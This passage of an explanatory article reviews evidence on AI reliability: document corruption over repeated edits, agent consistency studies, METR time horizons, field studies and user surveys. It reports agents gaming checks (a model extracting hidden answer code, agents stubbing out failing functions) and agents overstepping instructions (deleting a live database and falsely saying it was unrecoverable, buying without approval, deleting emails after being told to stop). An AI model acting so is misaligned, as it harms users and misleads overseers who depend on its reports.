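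A program compares the two versions by meaning. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and scores each part. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it considerably. This avoids the weaknesses of judge models, which the researchers found were poor at capturing such differences.

The table shows the average score, where 100 means nothing was lost. The last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more.

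| Model | After 2 steps | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. Most round trips did little harm, and a few large drops caused more than 80% of the total damage with every model. A user who checked the first few edits and found nothing wrong could therefore be misled. For example, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two steps, but after 20 steps Kimi K2.5 scored 64.1 and GPT-5 scored 48.3.

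Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors into it. An error such as a changed figure is harder to notice than a missing page.

Models did more damage to longer documents. GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 91 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents of about 10,000. Removing files on related topics that the model didn't need for its edits from the prompt raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8. The kind of document mattered even more. Seventeen of the 19 models edited Python code with essentially no loss, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields.

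The researchers gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did worse, by an average of six points. GPT-5.4 lost only about three. The researchers had expected the tools to help, because a model that can run code can change a file without retyping it. One reason they didn't help may be that the models often retyped files anyway. Even GPT-5.4 wrote out files directly slightly more often than it edited them with code.

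In the Hacker News thread *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, about the study, the commenter simonw objected that a tool for reading files and another for writing them amount to passing the whole document through the model again. The objection is not entirely fair, because the models could also run code, and could have written code to replace a single passage. But the researchers had not given them a ready-made tool for this, as many editing agents have. Such a tool leaves every other character alone, as a mask does for pixels.

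*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up from Microsoft, the researchers' employer, accepts that the set-up was simpler than a commercial system. It calls the benchmark a stress test and argues that products can reduce the damage with checks between steps and tools designed for particular files. Microsoft sells such products, and the note gives no data on how much these checks and tools help. The evidence shows that access to basic tools is not enough to prevent the damage, but it does not show how well a carefully built system would do.

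DELEGATE-52 also has no human score. A person who reorganised a long set of accounts ten times would get tired and make mistakes too. But people can move entries in a word processor without retyping them, so they would probably make a different kind of mistake, such as putting an entry in the wrong place with its amount still correct.

In a small extra test, Laban and colleagues applied the same method to images. After 20 steps, the best image models scored around 30, compared with 70 to 80 for the leading text models. The two scales measure different things, but the early results also suggest that image models do worse, since none scored above 65 after only two steps.

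### Trick questions and new variants

Critics can fairly object that the most famous failures are on trick questions. Questions like the one about the car wash spread online because models fail them, while people rarely share the ordinary questions that models get right. Once a question is famous, companies can train the next model to answer it. On this view, viral puzzles reveal little about ordinary use and soon go out of date.

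Many failures have disappeared. Most of the picture requests that failed in Ernest Davis's first round succeeded when he repeated them. Document editing has improved too. GPT-4o scored 14.7 on DELEGATE-52 after 20 steps, while GPT-5.4, which Laban and colleagues date 16 months later, scored 71.5. The test did not exist for most of that time, so training on it can't explain the gain.

A model can learn a famous puzzle without learning the skill behind it. The clearest example comes from the optical illusions in Vo and colleagues' test. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different in size because of the circles around them. All five models could name the illusion and give the standard answer, that the circles are equal. The researchers then drew versions in which one circle really was larger. The models were right on only 24% of altered illusions like this, much worse than guessing.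 Their overall score implies that they got about 78% of the originals right, so a test made up of classic illusions would have rated them quite highly.

Vo and colleagues later tested two newer models, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and found similarly poor results. The car-wash error also appeared in two other scenarios with the same structure, so correcting the answer to one question would not have fixed the underlying weakness.

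The objection also doesn't apply to every test, since some don't depend on a misleading hint in the question. Sato found 11000 by trying every short string in order, without looking for anything deceptive. BabyVision's puzzles test basic visual skills like those covered in children's textbooks, and DELEGATE-52 uses real documents with realistic editing instructions.

Anyone checking whether a failure has really gone should therefore test the new model on unpublished variants. A model that now answers "drive" should also recommend driving to a nearby garage for new tyres, but walking there to pay a bill.

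## Tests that repeat and reword the same task

Trying new variants of a puzzle shows whether a model has learned the skill behind it, while repeating or rewording the same task shows how likely a model that has succeeded once is to succeed again. Rabanser and colleagues repeated and reworded tasks in the Princeton study that produced the four-part account of reliability described earlier. They presented the study in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

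The researchers ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, and the newest was Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. They concluded that accuracy had risen steadily over those two years while reliability had improved only slightly.

### Tasks and conditions

The agents worked on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, contains questions that people find conceptually simple but that take several steps to answer, such as searching the web, reading a spreadsheet and running code. People typically get more than 90% right. The researchers used 165 of these tasks. The second was the airline version of τ-bench, the customer-service test. An agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's policies and changes a database of bookings. It succeeds only if the final database is exactly correct.

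τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but the researchers used only 26. In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set and the clean one. Accuracy was much higher on the clean tasks, and almost every agent scored better for predictability and safety. A wrong answer key makes an agent look overconfident, because the agent is rightly sure of a solution that the benchmark marks as a failure. Consistency did not reliably improve, probably because an agent can fail a task with a wrong key every time, which counts as consistent. These errors are in the airline tasks, whereas the GPT-4o results given earlier came from τ-bench's retail tasks.

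Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways.

- For rewording, GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One of its versions read "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls".
- For tool faults, software interfered with 20% of the agent's calls to its tools, for example by simulating a timeout or a server error.
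- For changed formats, the tools returned the same information in a different form, such as "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00", or used new names for the same fields.

After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o checked the record of each run for rule violations, such as refunding too much or skipping an identity check.

The researchers set temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero where they could. They warn that this may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, don't offer this setting, so these ran with their usual randomness. By the paper's classification, four of the five models from 2024 ran at temperature zero, but only three of the seven released since November 2025 did. The comparison over time may therefore understate how much consistency has improved.

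### Outcome consistency

To measure how often an agent gets the same result, the researchers calculate p, the share of successful runs, for each task. They then average a simple formula over all tasks:

outcome consistency = mean of (2p − 1)²

| Successes in five runs | p | Score for the task |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.04 |

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is p(1 − p) and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

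Five failures score as well as five successes because the measure is meant to separate consistency from skill. Of the two hypothetical models described earlier, Gap scores 1, and Scatter, which has a 90% chance of success on every task, would score 0.64 over a very large number of runs. Using only five runs slightly overstates an agent's consistency, because the results sometimes agree by luck. If an agent has an even chance of solving a task, it scores 0.2 on that task on average, although the true value is 0.

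According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that accompanies the paper, an earlier preprint of the study used a formula that mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results. Four successes out of five therefore scored the same as three. Four readers pointed this out, and the final paper uses the formula above. Outcome-consistency scores from the preprint are too low and can't be compared with the newer ones.

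Several of the study's other metrics need a short explanation.

- Trajectory consistency compares the agent's actions across runs, both the kinds of action and their order.
- Resource consistency measures how much cost, time and the number of tool calls vary.
- Robustness is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under the original ones, with a maximum of 1.
- Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Ratings that carry no information score 0.5.
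- Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule.

### What the repeated runs showed

The tracker gives scores for all 15 agents. The table below averages them separately for the four most accurate, which solved 75% to 80% of the tasks, and the other eleven, which solved 17% to 71%.

| Measure (1 is best) | Four most accurate agents | Other eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.69 |
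| Robustness to tool faults | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Calibration | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Discrimination | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Compliance | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Rabanser and colleagues say outcome consistency was low for every model. A score of 0.84 means an agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for between a sixth and a quarter of the tasks, depending on how evenly its successes and failures were split. A score of 0.69 means mixed results on between a third and a half. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 because it failed most tasks every time.

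The agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Their costs also varied, especially on GAIA, where agents can use the web and so have many more ways to proceed. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so they vary more from run to run.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly underconfident. But on τ-bench all the agents were still much too confident, and only the newer Claude models were somewhat better calibrated.

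Progress on discrimination was much weaker. It generally improved on τ-bench, but from such a low level that most agents' confidence still gave no useful warning of failure. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had a modest ability to pick out their likely failures. On GAIA, most agents had some ability to do this, but newer models were no better at it than older ones, and some were worse. The most accurate agent in the tracker, which solved 80% of all tasks, scored only 0.54 for discrimination, meaning that one of its successes would have a higher confidence rating than one of its failures only slightly more than half the time.

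Rewording the tasks made many of the agents less accurate. The four most accurate agents kept 84% to 90% of their original accuracy when the task was worded casually. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, where even a slightly misread request usually leads to one of a few possible actions. Several models lost much more on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an agent that misreads a GAIA question may start a completely different search and base every later step on it.

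Some of that loss may come from the rewordings, because GPT-4o could have dropped a detail the agent needed when rewording a task, even though software discarded very short versions. The robustness score can also miss harm. If a new wording caused an agent to fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its accuracy would not change and its robustness score would be a perfect 1.

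The agents' near-perfect scores for tool faults are less impressive than they look because, according to the study's pseudocode, the software retried each faulty call up to three times before the agent saw an error. Successive retries had a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three would fail about 10% of the time, so an agent would see an error on only about 2% of its calls. The researchers acknowledge that their disruptions cover only a small part of what agents meet in real use.

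The newest models broke rules less often. In the tracker, the four most accurate agents broke at least one rule in 1% to 6% of tasks, compared with 33% for the least accurate agent. On τ-bench, the most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a refund.

The researchers weight violations at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. For nine of the 15 agents, the average weight in tasks with a violation was above 0.5, which is possible only if some of those violations were high-severity. Such violations were still rare as a share of all tasks. The study leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging over many harmless runs could hide a rare disaster.

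### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

The study's headline depends on that overall score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness. The score is hard to interpret because outcome consistency makes up only one-ninth of it, while another two-ninths reward an agent for taking the same steps at the same cost. Someone who only needs the right answer may not care whether the steps or cost vary.

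Accuracy and reliability also have no common unit, so it isn't obvious what it means for one to lag behind the other. Between the least and most accurate agents in the tracker, accuracy rises from 17% to 80% and the reliability score rises from 0.69 to 0.85. The reliability gain looks small partly because robustness, which makes up a third of the score, was already close to its maximum for weak agents. Measured by distance from a perfect score, the error rate fell by three-quarters and the reliability shortfall fell by half, so accuracy still improved more, but the difference is smaller.

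The reliability score also depends on accuracy more than the researchers suggest when they call their metrics independent of it. An agent that solves 90% of tasks can't score below 0.64 for outcome consistency, whereas one that solves half of them can score zero. Predictability has a similar problem. The overall score measures it with the Brier score, which depends on the squared difference between confidence and result:

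predictability = 1 − mean of (confidence − result)²

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every task has no discrimination, but it would score 0.84 if it solved 80% of its tasks and 0.48 if it solved 20%. The tracker's most accurate agent scored 0.81, slightly less than if it had reported 80% every time.

Accuracy and the overall reliability score rank the 15 agents in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. Part of that agreement is automatic, for the reasons above, so some of the small improvement in reliability over the two years may simply reflect higher accuracy.

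The individual measures support the headline better than the average does. The four most accurate agents solved many more tasks than the rest but hardly differed from them in discrimination or in robustness to rewording. The tracker also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

The researchers acknowledge other limits to the study. Its two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and with only 26 τ-bench tasks, a single task changes an agent's accuracy by almost four percentage points. The study ran each benchmark with one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Another scaffold could produce different results, and the team plans to test commercial ones such as Claude Code and Codex. The safety scores depend on judgments by GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is older than most of the agents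 it judged.

Problems with the GAIA scaffold show how easily such software can distort the results. Agents could find the correct answers in a file on the test system or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. They also failed every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version. The missing component would have lowered accuracy but raised outcome consistency, since an agent that can't open a file fails in every run.

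Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning should count as a failure, and that a system should get credit for recognising that it lacks the evidence to answer and passing the task to a person. The Princeton accuracy scores make neither distinction. Rabanser and colleagues reply to objections of this kind that engineers define reliability as the chance of working without failure for a set time under set conditions. For agents, nobody has yet agreed on what counts as a failure or which conditions to assume. They offer their metrics as a practical starting point until there is agreement.

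### The objection that capability will bring reliability

A model that solved every task would also be perfectly consistent, and it would be perfectly calibrated if it always reported complete confidence. On this view, developers who keep improving capability will also get reliability, so there is little point in measuring reliability separately.

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a perfect model, but say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to remain true because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. As long as models are imperfect, two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as Gap and Scatter do. An agent may also do well on a benchmark but fail when users phrase their requests differently.

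The reply is persuasive for only some parts of reliability. By the formula, outcome consistency has to rise as accuracy approaches 100%, and an agent that solves 99% of its tasks must score at least 0.96 on it. Higher accuracy doesn't force discrimination to improve, because an agent that fails once in 100 tasks could still report the same confidence every time. Nor does accuracy limit how much damage the remaining failure does.

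In the appendix, the researchers also accept the objection that some of these qualities are not always desirable. Someone using an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time, and an agent that always follows the same route may cope badly with an obstacle. They suggest that users weight each measure to suit their purpose or leave it out. This is sensible, but it weakens the case for summarising two years of progress in a single average with fixed weights.

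The tracker lists no model newer than Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it can't show whether the pattern holds for GPT-6 Astra and other models from the second half of 2026.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures reliability by comparing the length of tasks a model can complete at different success rates. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time. The 80% horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 80% of the time.

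As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays experts to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each of more than 100 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon equals h divided by 4^(1/b). When b is small, the curve is flat and the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one.

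The next table gives estimates from METR's original set of tasks. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from a forum post by tdko, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |

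From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than tripled, but the 80% horizon grew by only about a third. As in the Princeton finding, the newer model could sometimes do much longer tasks, but not dependably. This evidence is weak because METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR also reports that the two horizons have followed very similar trends, so three models are too few to show that they are diverging.

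An 80% success rate is still too low for many purposes, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. Extending the fitted curve to 99% gives about half a minute for GPT-5 and about seven seconds for Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.5 has the longer horizon at both 50% and 80%. These figures aren't realistic estimates of what either model can do, because they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve in a range where METR has few tasks.

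The forum post *How to game the METR plot* makes a related criticism of the 50% horizon. It argues that, once METR assumes this kind of curve, a new model needs to solve only a little more than its predecessor to continue the exponential trend. METR also tends to add models it expects to advance the frontier.

A 50% horizon describes a model's success rate across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. With six runs per task, that gives a pass@6 of about 67% and a pass^6 of about 33%. Its outcome consistency, as the Princeton study defines it, would be between 0.67 and 0.81. GPT-5 therefore fell between Gap and Scatter on these tasks.

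### Newer horizon estimates

Measuring horizons has become harder as models have improved. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models. Most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that even on the larger set, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of about 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR with too few failures to find the model's limit. METR now warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

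Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. In June, METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the summary before publication. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives three estimates of Sol's 50% horizon.

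| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The lowest of the three estimates is the most relevant to a user who wants the work done, because a program that passes a test by copying the expected answer won't work on new data.

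In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a second-hand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that the models still fall short of people on work that requires judgement. If the one-week figure is a 50% horizon and the ratios in the table above still hold, the 80% horizon would be between about four and nine hours, though newer models may well have a different ratio.

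METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such results with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks that models completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecast from METR's chart. The slower growth could be due to the higher standard of success, the messier work, or both. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, which gives some support to the second explanation.

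A test by Epoch AI also suggests that high capability scores don't guarantee acceptable work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A model could fall short because it can't do the work at all or because it does it well only some of the time, and telling which requires repeated runs of the same tasks.

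## Incidents, field studies and surveys of systems in use

When people connect a model to their accounts and databases, a mistake can cost money or destroy data before anyone has seen it, whereas a mistake in a test usually has no effect outside the test. Reports from real use describe the consequences of such mistakes, and a few field studies also show where models work dependably.

### Four incidents

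In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose tools write and host software. According to his posts on X, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he did restore it. His instruction existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent could still change live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

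In February 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported in The Washington Post that he had asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought eggs without his approval, at a total cost of $31.43, although OpenAI had said the agent would ask before buying anything. Since the order went through, nothing outside the model can have required his approval. OpenAI acknowledged the failure and said it would improve the safeguard.

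New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that its answers encouraged them to break the law. According to the answers reporters received, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, employers could take a cut of workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in New York. Nobody checked the answers before users saw them. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings, which left users to check the answers themselves, even though they were asking because they didn't know the law. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

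In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported on X that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had deleted emails in bulk from her inbox without her approval. She had asked it to suggest emails to delete but to take no action until she approved. It kept deleting after she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer and ended the program. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, her real inbox produced too much text for the model to take in at once, so the software condensed the earlier conversation and left out her instruction. Afterwards the agent saved a rule about asking first to its memory file. TechCrunch reported the story but could not verify it independently.

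Lemkin, Fowler and Yue all relied on the model to follow a rule. An agent that obeys a rule 99% of the time will still break it about once in every 100 occasions. Replit's separation of databases is a stronger safeguard, because an agent can't delete a live database it has no access to. The rule in OpenClaw's memory file is only another instruction, and could fail as the first one did. In 2026, AI companies also disclosed that agents had accessed outside computer systems without authorisation, so enforced limits are needed for more than small consumer mishaps.

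### Why incident reports give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of uses. A list of incidents contains only the failures that somebody noticed and reported:

expected reports = uses × chance of failure × chance that someone reports a failure

Suppose a list contains ten cases of agents deleting a database. If agents had worked on databases a million times and people had reported every deletion, the failure rate would be one in 100,000. If agents had done so only 10,000 times and people had reported one deletion in ten, the rate would be one in 100. The same list could therefore come from failure rates that differ by a factor of a thousand. A growing list also doesn't show that agents are getting worse, because more people may be using them.

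Reporting is also selective. Fowler was writing a column about Operator, Lemkin had a large following, and Yue's job made her story newsworthy. A small firm that lost a database might tell only its supplier. Surprising or funny failures also spread much more widely than dull ones, such as a wrong date in a spreadsheet.

Some failures are never discovered. A shopkeeper who refused cash on the chatbot's advice might not find out that the advice was wrong. The Markup's reporters found the errors because they asked questions whose answers they could check. They also repeated a question, which is rare in incident reports. Ten members of staff asked about housing vouchers, and all ten got the wrong answer, although a reporter had received the right one at least once. If the chatbot had been wrong less than 74% of the time on that question, ten wrong answers in a row would have had less than a 5%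 chance. This is good evidence of a high error rate on that question, but not of the error rate on other questions.

Near misses also go unreported. If Fowler had been watching and had cancelled the order at the last step, the model would have made the same mistake, but there would have been no story. Replit and OpenAI could count how often their agents start a risky action and how often a person or a program stops it. These counts would be far more informative than a longer list of accidents.

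### A company that doubled its output of code

Some field studies do record the total number of cases, which is needed to calculate a rate. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It covers 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before someone merges them into the main version. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

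By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company had labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored, but AI may not explain the whole increase. The researchers estimated a gain of 1.46 times when they compared developers with their own earlier output and allowed for changes that affected everyone. Two other methods gave smaller average gains that were not clearly different from zero.

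Despite the extra volume, there was no obvious surge in faulty code. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times, but the number of all pull requests rose by 1.8 times. In the two weeks after merging an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than to open a new feature.

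The merge rate is less reassuring. He and colleagues call it stable, but it fell from 91% to 85%, according to a footnote, so the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. The checks behind that rate also changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

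A change that a careful colleague would have rejected in 2024 may now get through, so a similar merge rate doesn't guarantee similar quality. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they say their measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. They also consider the company unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on spending and many new code repositories.

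The decline in human review may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated that gap.

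Neither study measures how reliable the model is on a single attempt. A developer may discard several bad versions before opening a pull request, and nobody counts those. The company's record shows that developers, models, tests and reviewers can together produce usable code on a large scale.

### The port of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a process in much more detail. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs and builds JavaScript software. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so he is describing his employer's model. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. The work took 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Claude running at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code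 well would have needed about a year.

He used three kinds of checks to catch errors in the model's translation. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, and were instructed to assume it was wrong. The Rust compiler, which rejects code that breaks the language's rules, produced a list of about 16,000 errors for the agents to work through. Bun's existing tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check the new version as well as the old one. On Linux, these tests make about 1.39 million individual checks.

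The agents needed this supervision. Within two minutes of starting on the full set of files, some were running commands that set aside or discarded one another's unsaved work. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions and both problems stopped. But some of Bun's tests can exhaust a computer's resources, and for those he wanted "stronger isolation than 'please'". He had the operating system limit their memory and processing power, but the machine still crashed several times.

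The new version eventually passed every test on all six platforms, and Sumner merged it. The team has since found and fixed 19 regressions, faults that the old version didn't have. One came from a line of code that both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Rust leaves that kind of check out of the finished program, so the file was added in the developers' debugging version but not in the finished one. This broke a feature that updates web pages during development. Even a test suite with a million checks can miss a fault that appears only under conditions it doesn't cover.

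Nineteen faults in half a million lines is a very good result if the number is close to complete, but it includes only the faults that someone has found. Sumner published the account before the new version was formally released, although Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had been using that version since 17 June. Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic is shipping the new version but not that it has few faults.

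Software suits this way of working because a failed attempt does no harm until someone releases it, and a computer can easily repeat the tests as often as necessary. Version control, which stores earlier states of the code, lets developers undo a bad change. A port is an especially easy case because the old program defines the correct behaviour. Random errors like those of the hypothetical model Scatter matter least under these conditions.

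Few everyday tasks come with such checks. No test suite could detect that Tom May's image editor had replaced a hand, and a shopkeeper with a legal question may act on the first answer. Some software work lacks these protections too. One of the commands that Sumner's agents ran can destroy work, as the command that emptied Lemkin's database did. Sumner lost little because the agents had only just started and Bun's original code was safe, whereas Lemkin's agent was changing live data.

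The port is also a single success, and a developer who gave up on a similar project would be less likely to write about it. Success stories, like incident reports, therefore don't show how many attempts were made in total.

### What Claude users told Anthropic

Surveys record failures that never make the news. The largest survey here is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. A version of Claude asked them what they would want AI to do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether AI could develop in ways that would go against their vision or values.

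Claude also sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could count towards several. Unreliability was the most common concern, at 26.7%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22.3% and loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. Unreliability covers invented facts, false citations and the effort of checking everything. People raised it themselves rather than picking it from a list, which makes its top ranking more informative.

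A second analysis covered benefits and harms mentioned anywhere in the interview. In it, 37% of people described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, while 22% described AI as a help in making them. About four-fifths of those who described unreliability spoke from experience. Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliability themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual benefits to their decisions. Across the survey, 81% of people said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted.

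The gap between 26.7% and 37% shows how much the result depends on what the classifier counts. Neither figure is a failure rate, because someone who has seen one wrong answer in a thousand can count the same as someone who sees one every day. People were also talking about AI in general, including other companies' products.

The respondents were Claude account holders who chose to give an interview, and Anthropic notes that they were active users who had found enough value to continue. They don't represent the public, or even everyone who has tried AI. People who gave up because of errors are largely missing, which probably makes the figures for unreliability too low. Some respondents may also have softened their criticism because they were talking to the company's own product. But people with a complaint may have been keener to take part. A survey like this can identify the problems users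 care about and show that many of them have met errors personally. Measuring how often those errors happen would require a random sample of users and a record of what they asked and received.

### An audit of answers about the news

Audits come closer to this by asking the products people use a fixed set of realistic questions. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised one with the BBC and reported it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 real audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 of the answers.

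The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common were significant problems with sources, found in 31% of answers, such as a cited page that did not support the claim. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% and missing context in 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sources, compared with about a third for the other three. Including minor problems raises the overall figure from 45% to 81%, so a quoted figure is unclear without its threshold.

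The assistants did better on simple factual questions. Not counting problems with sources, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup and 14% of answers about where Elon Musk is from. They found such problems in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which kept changing. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study.

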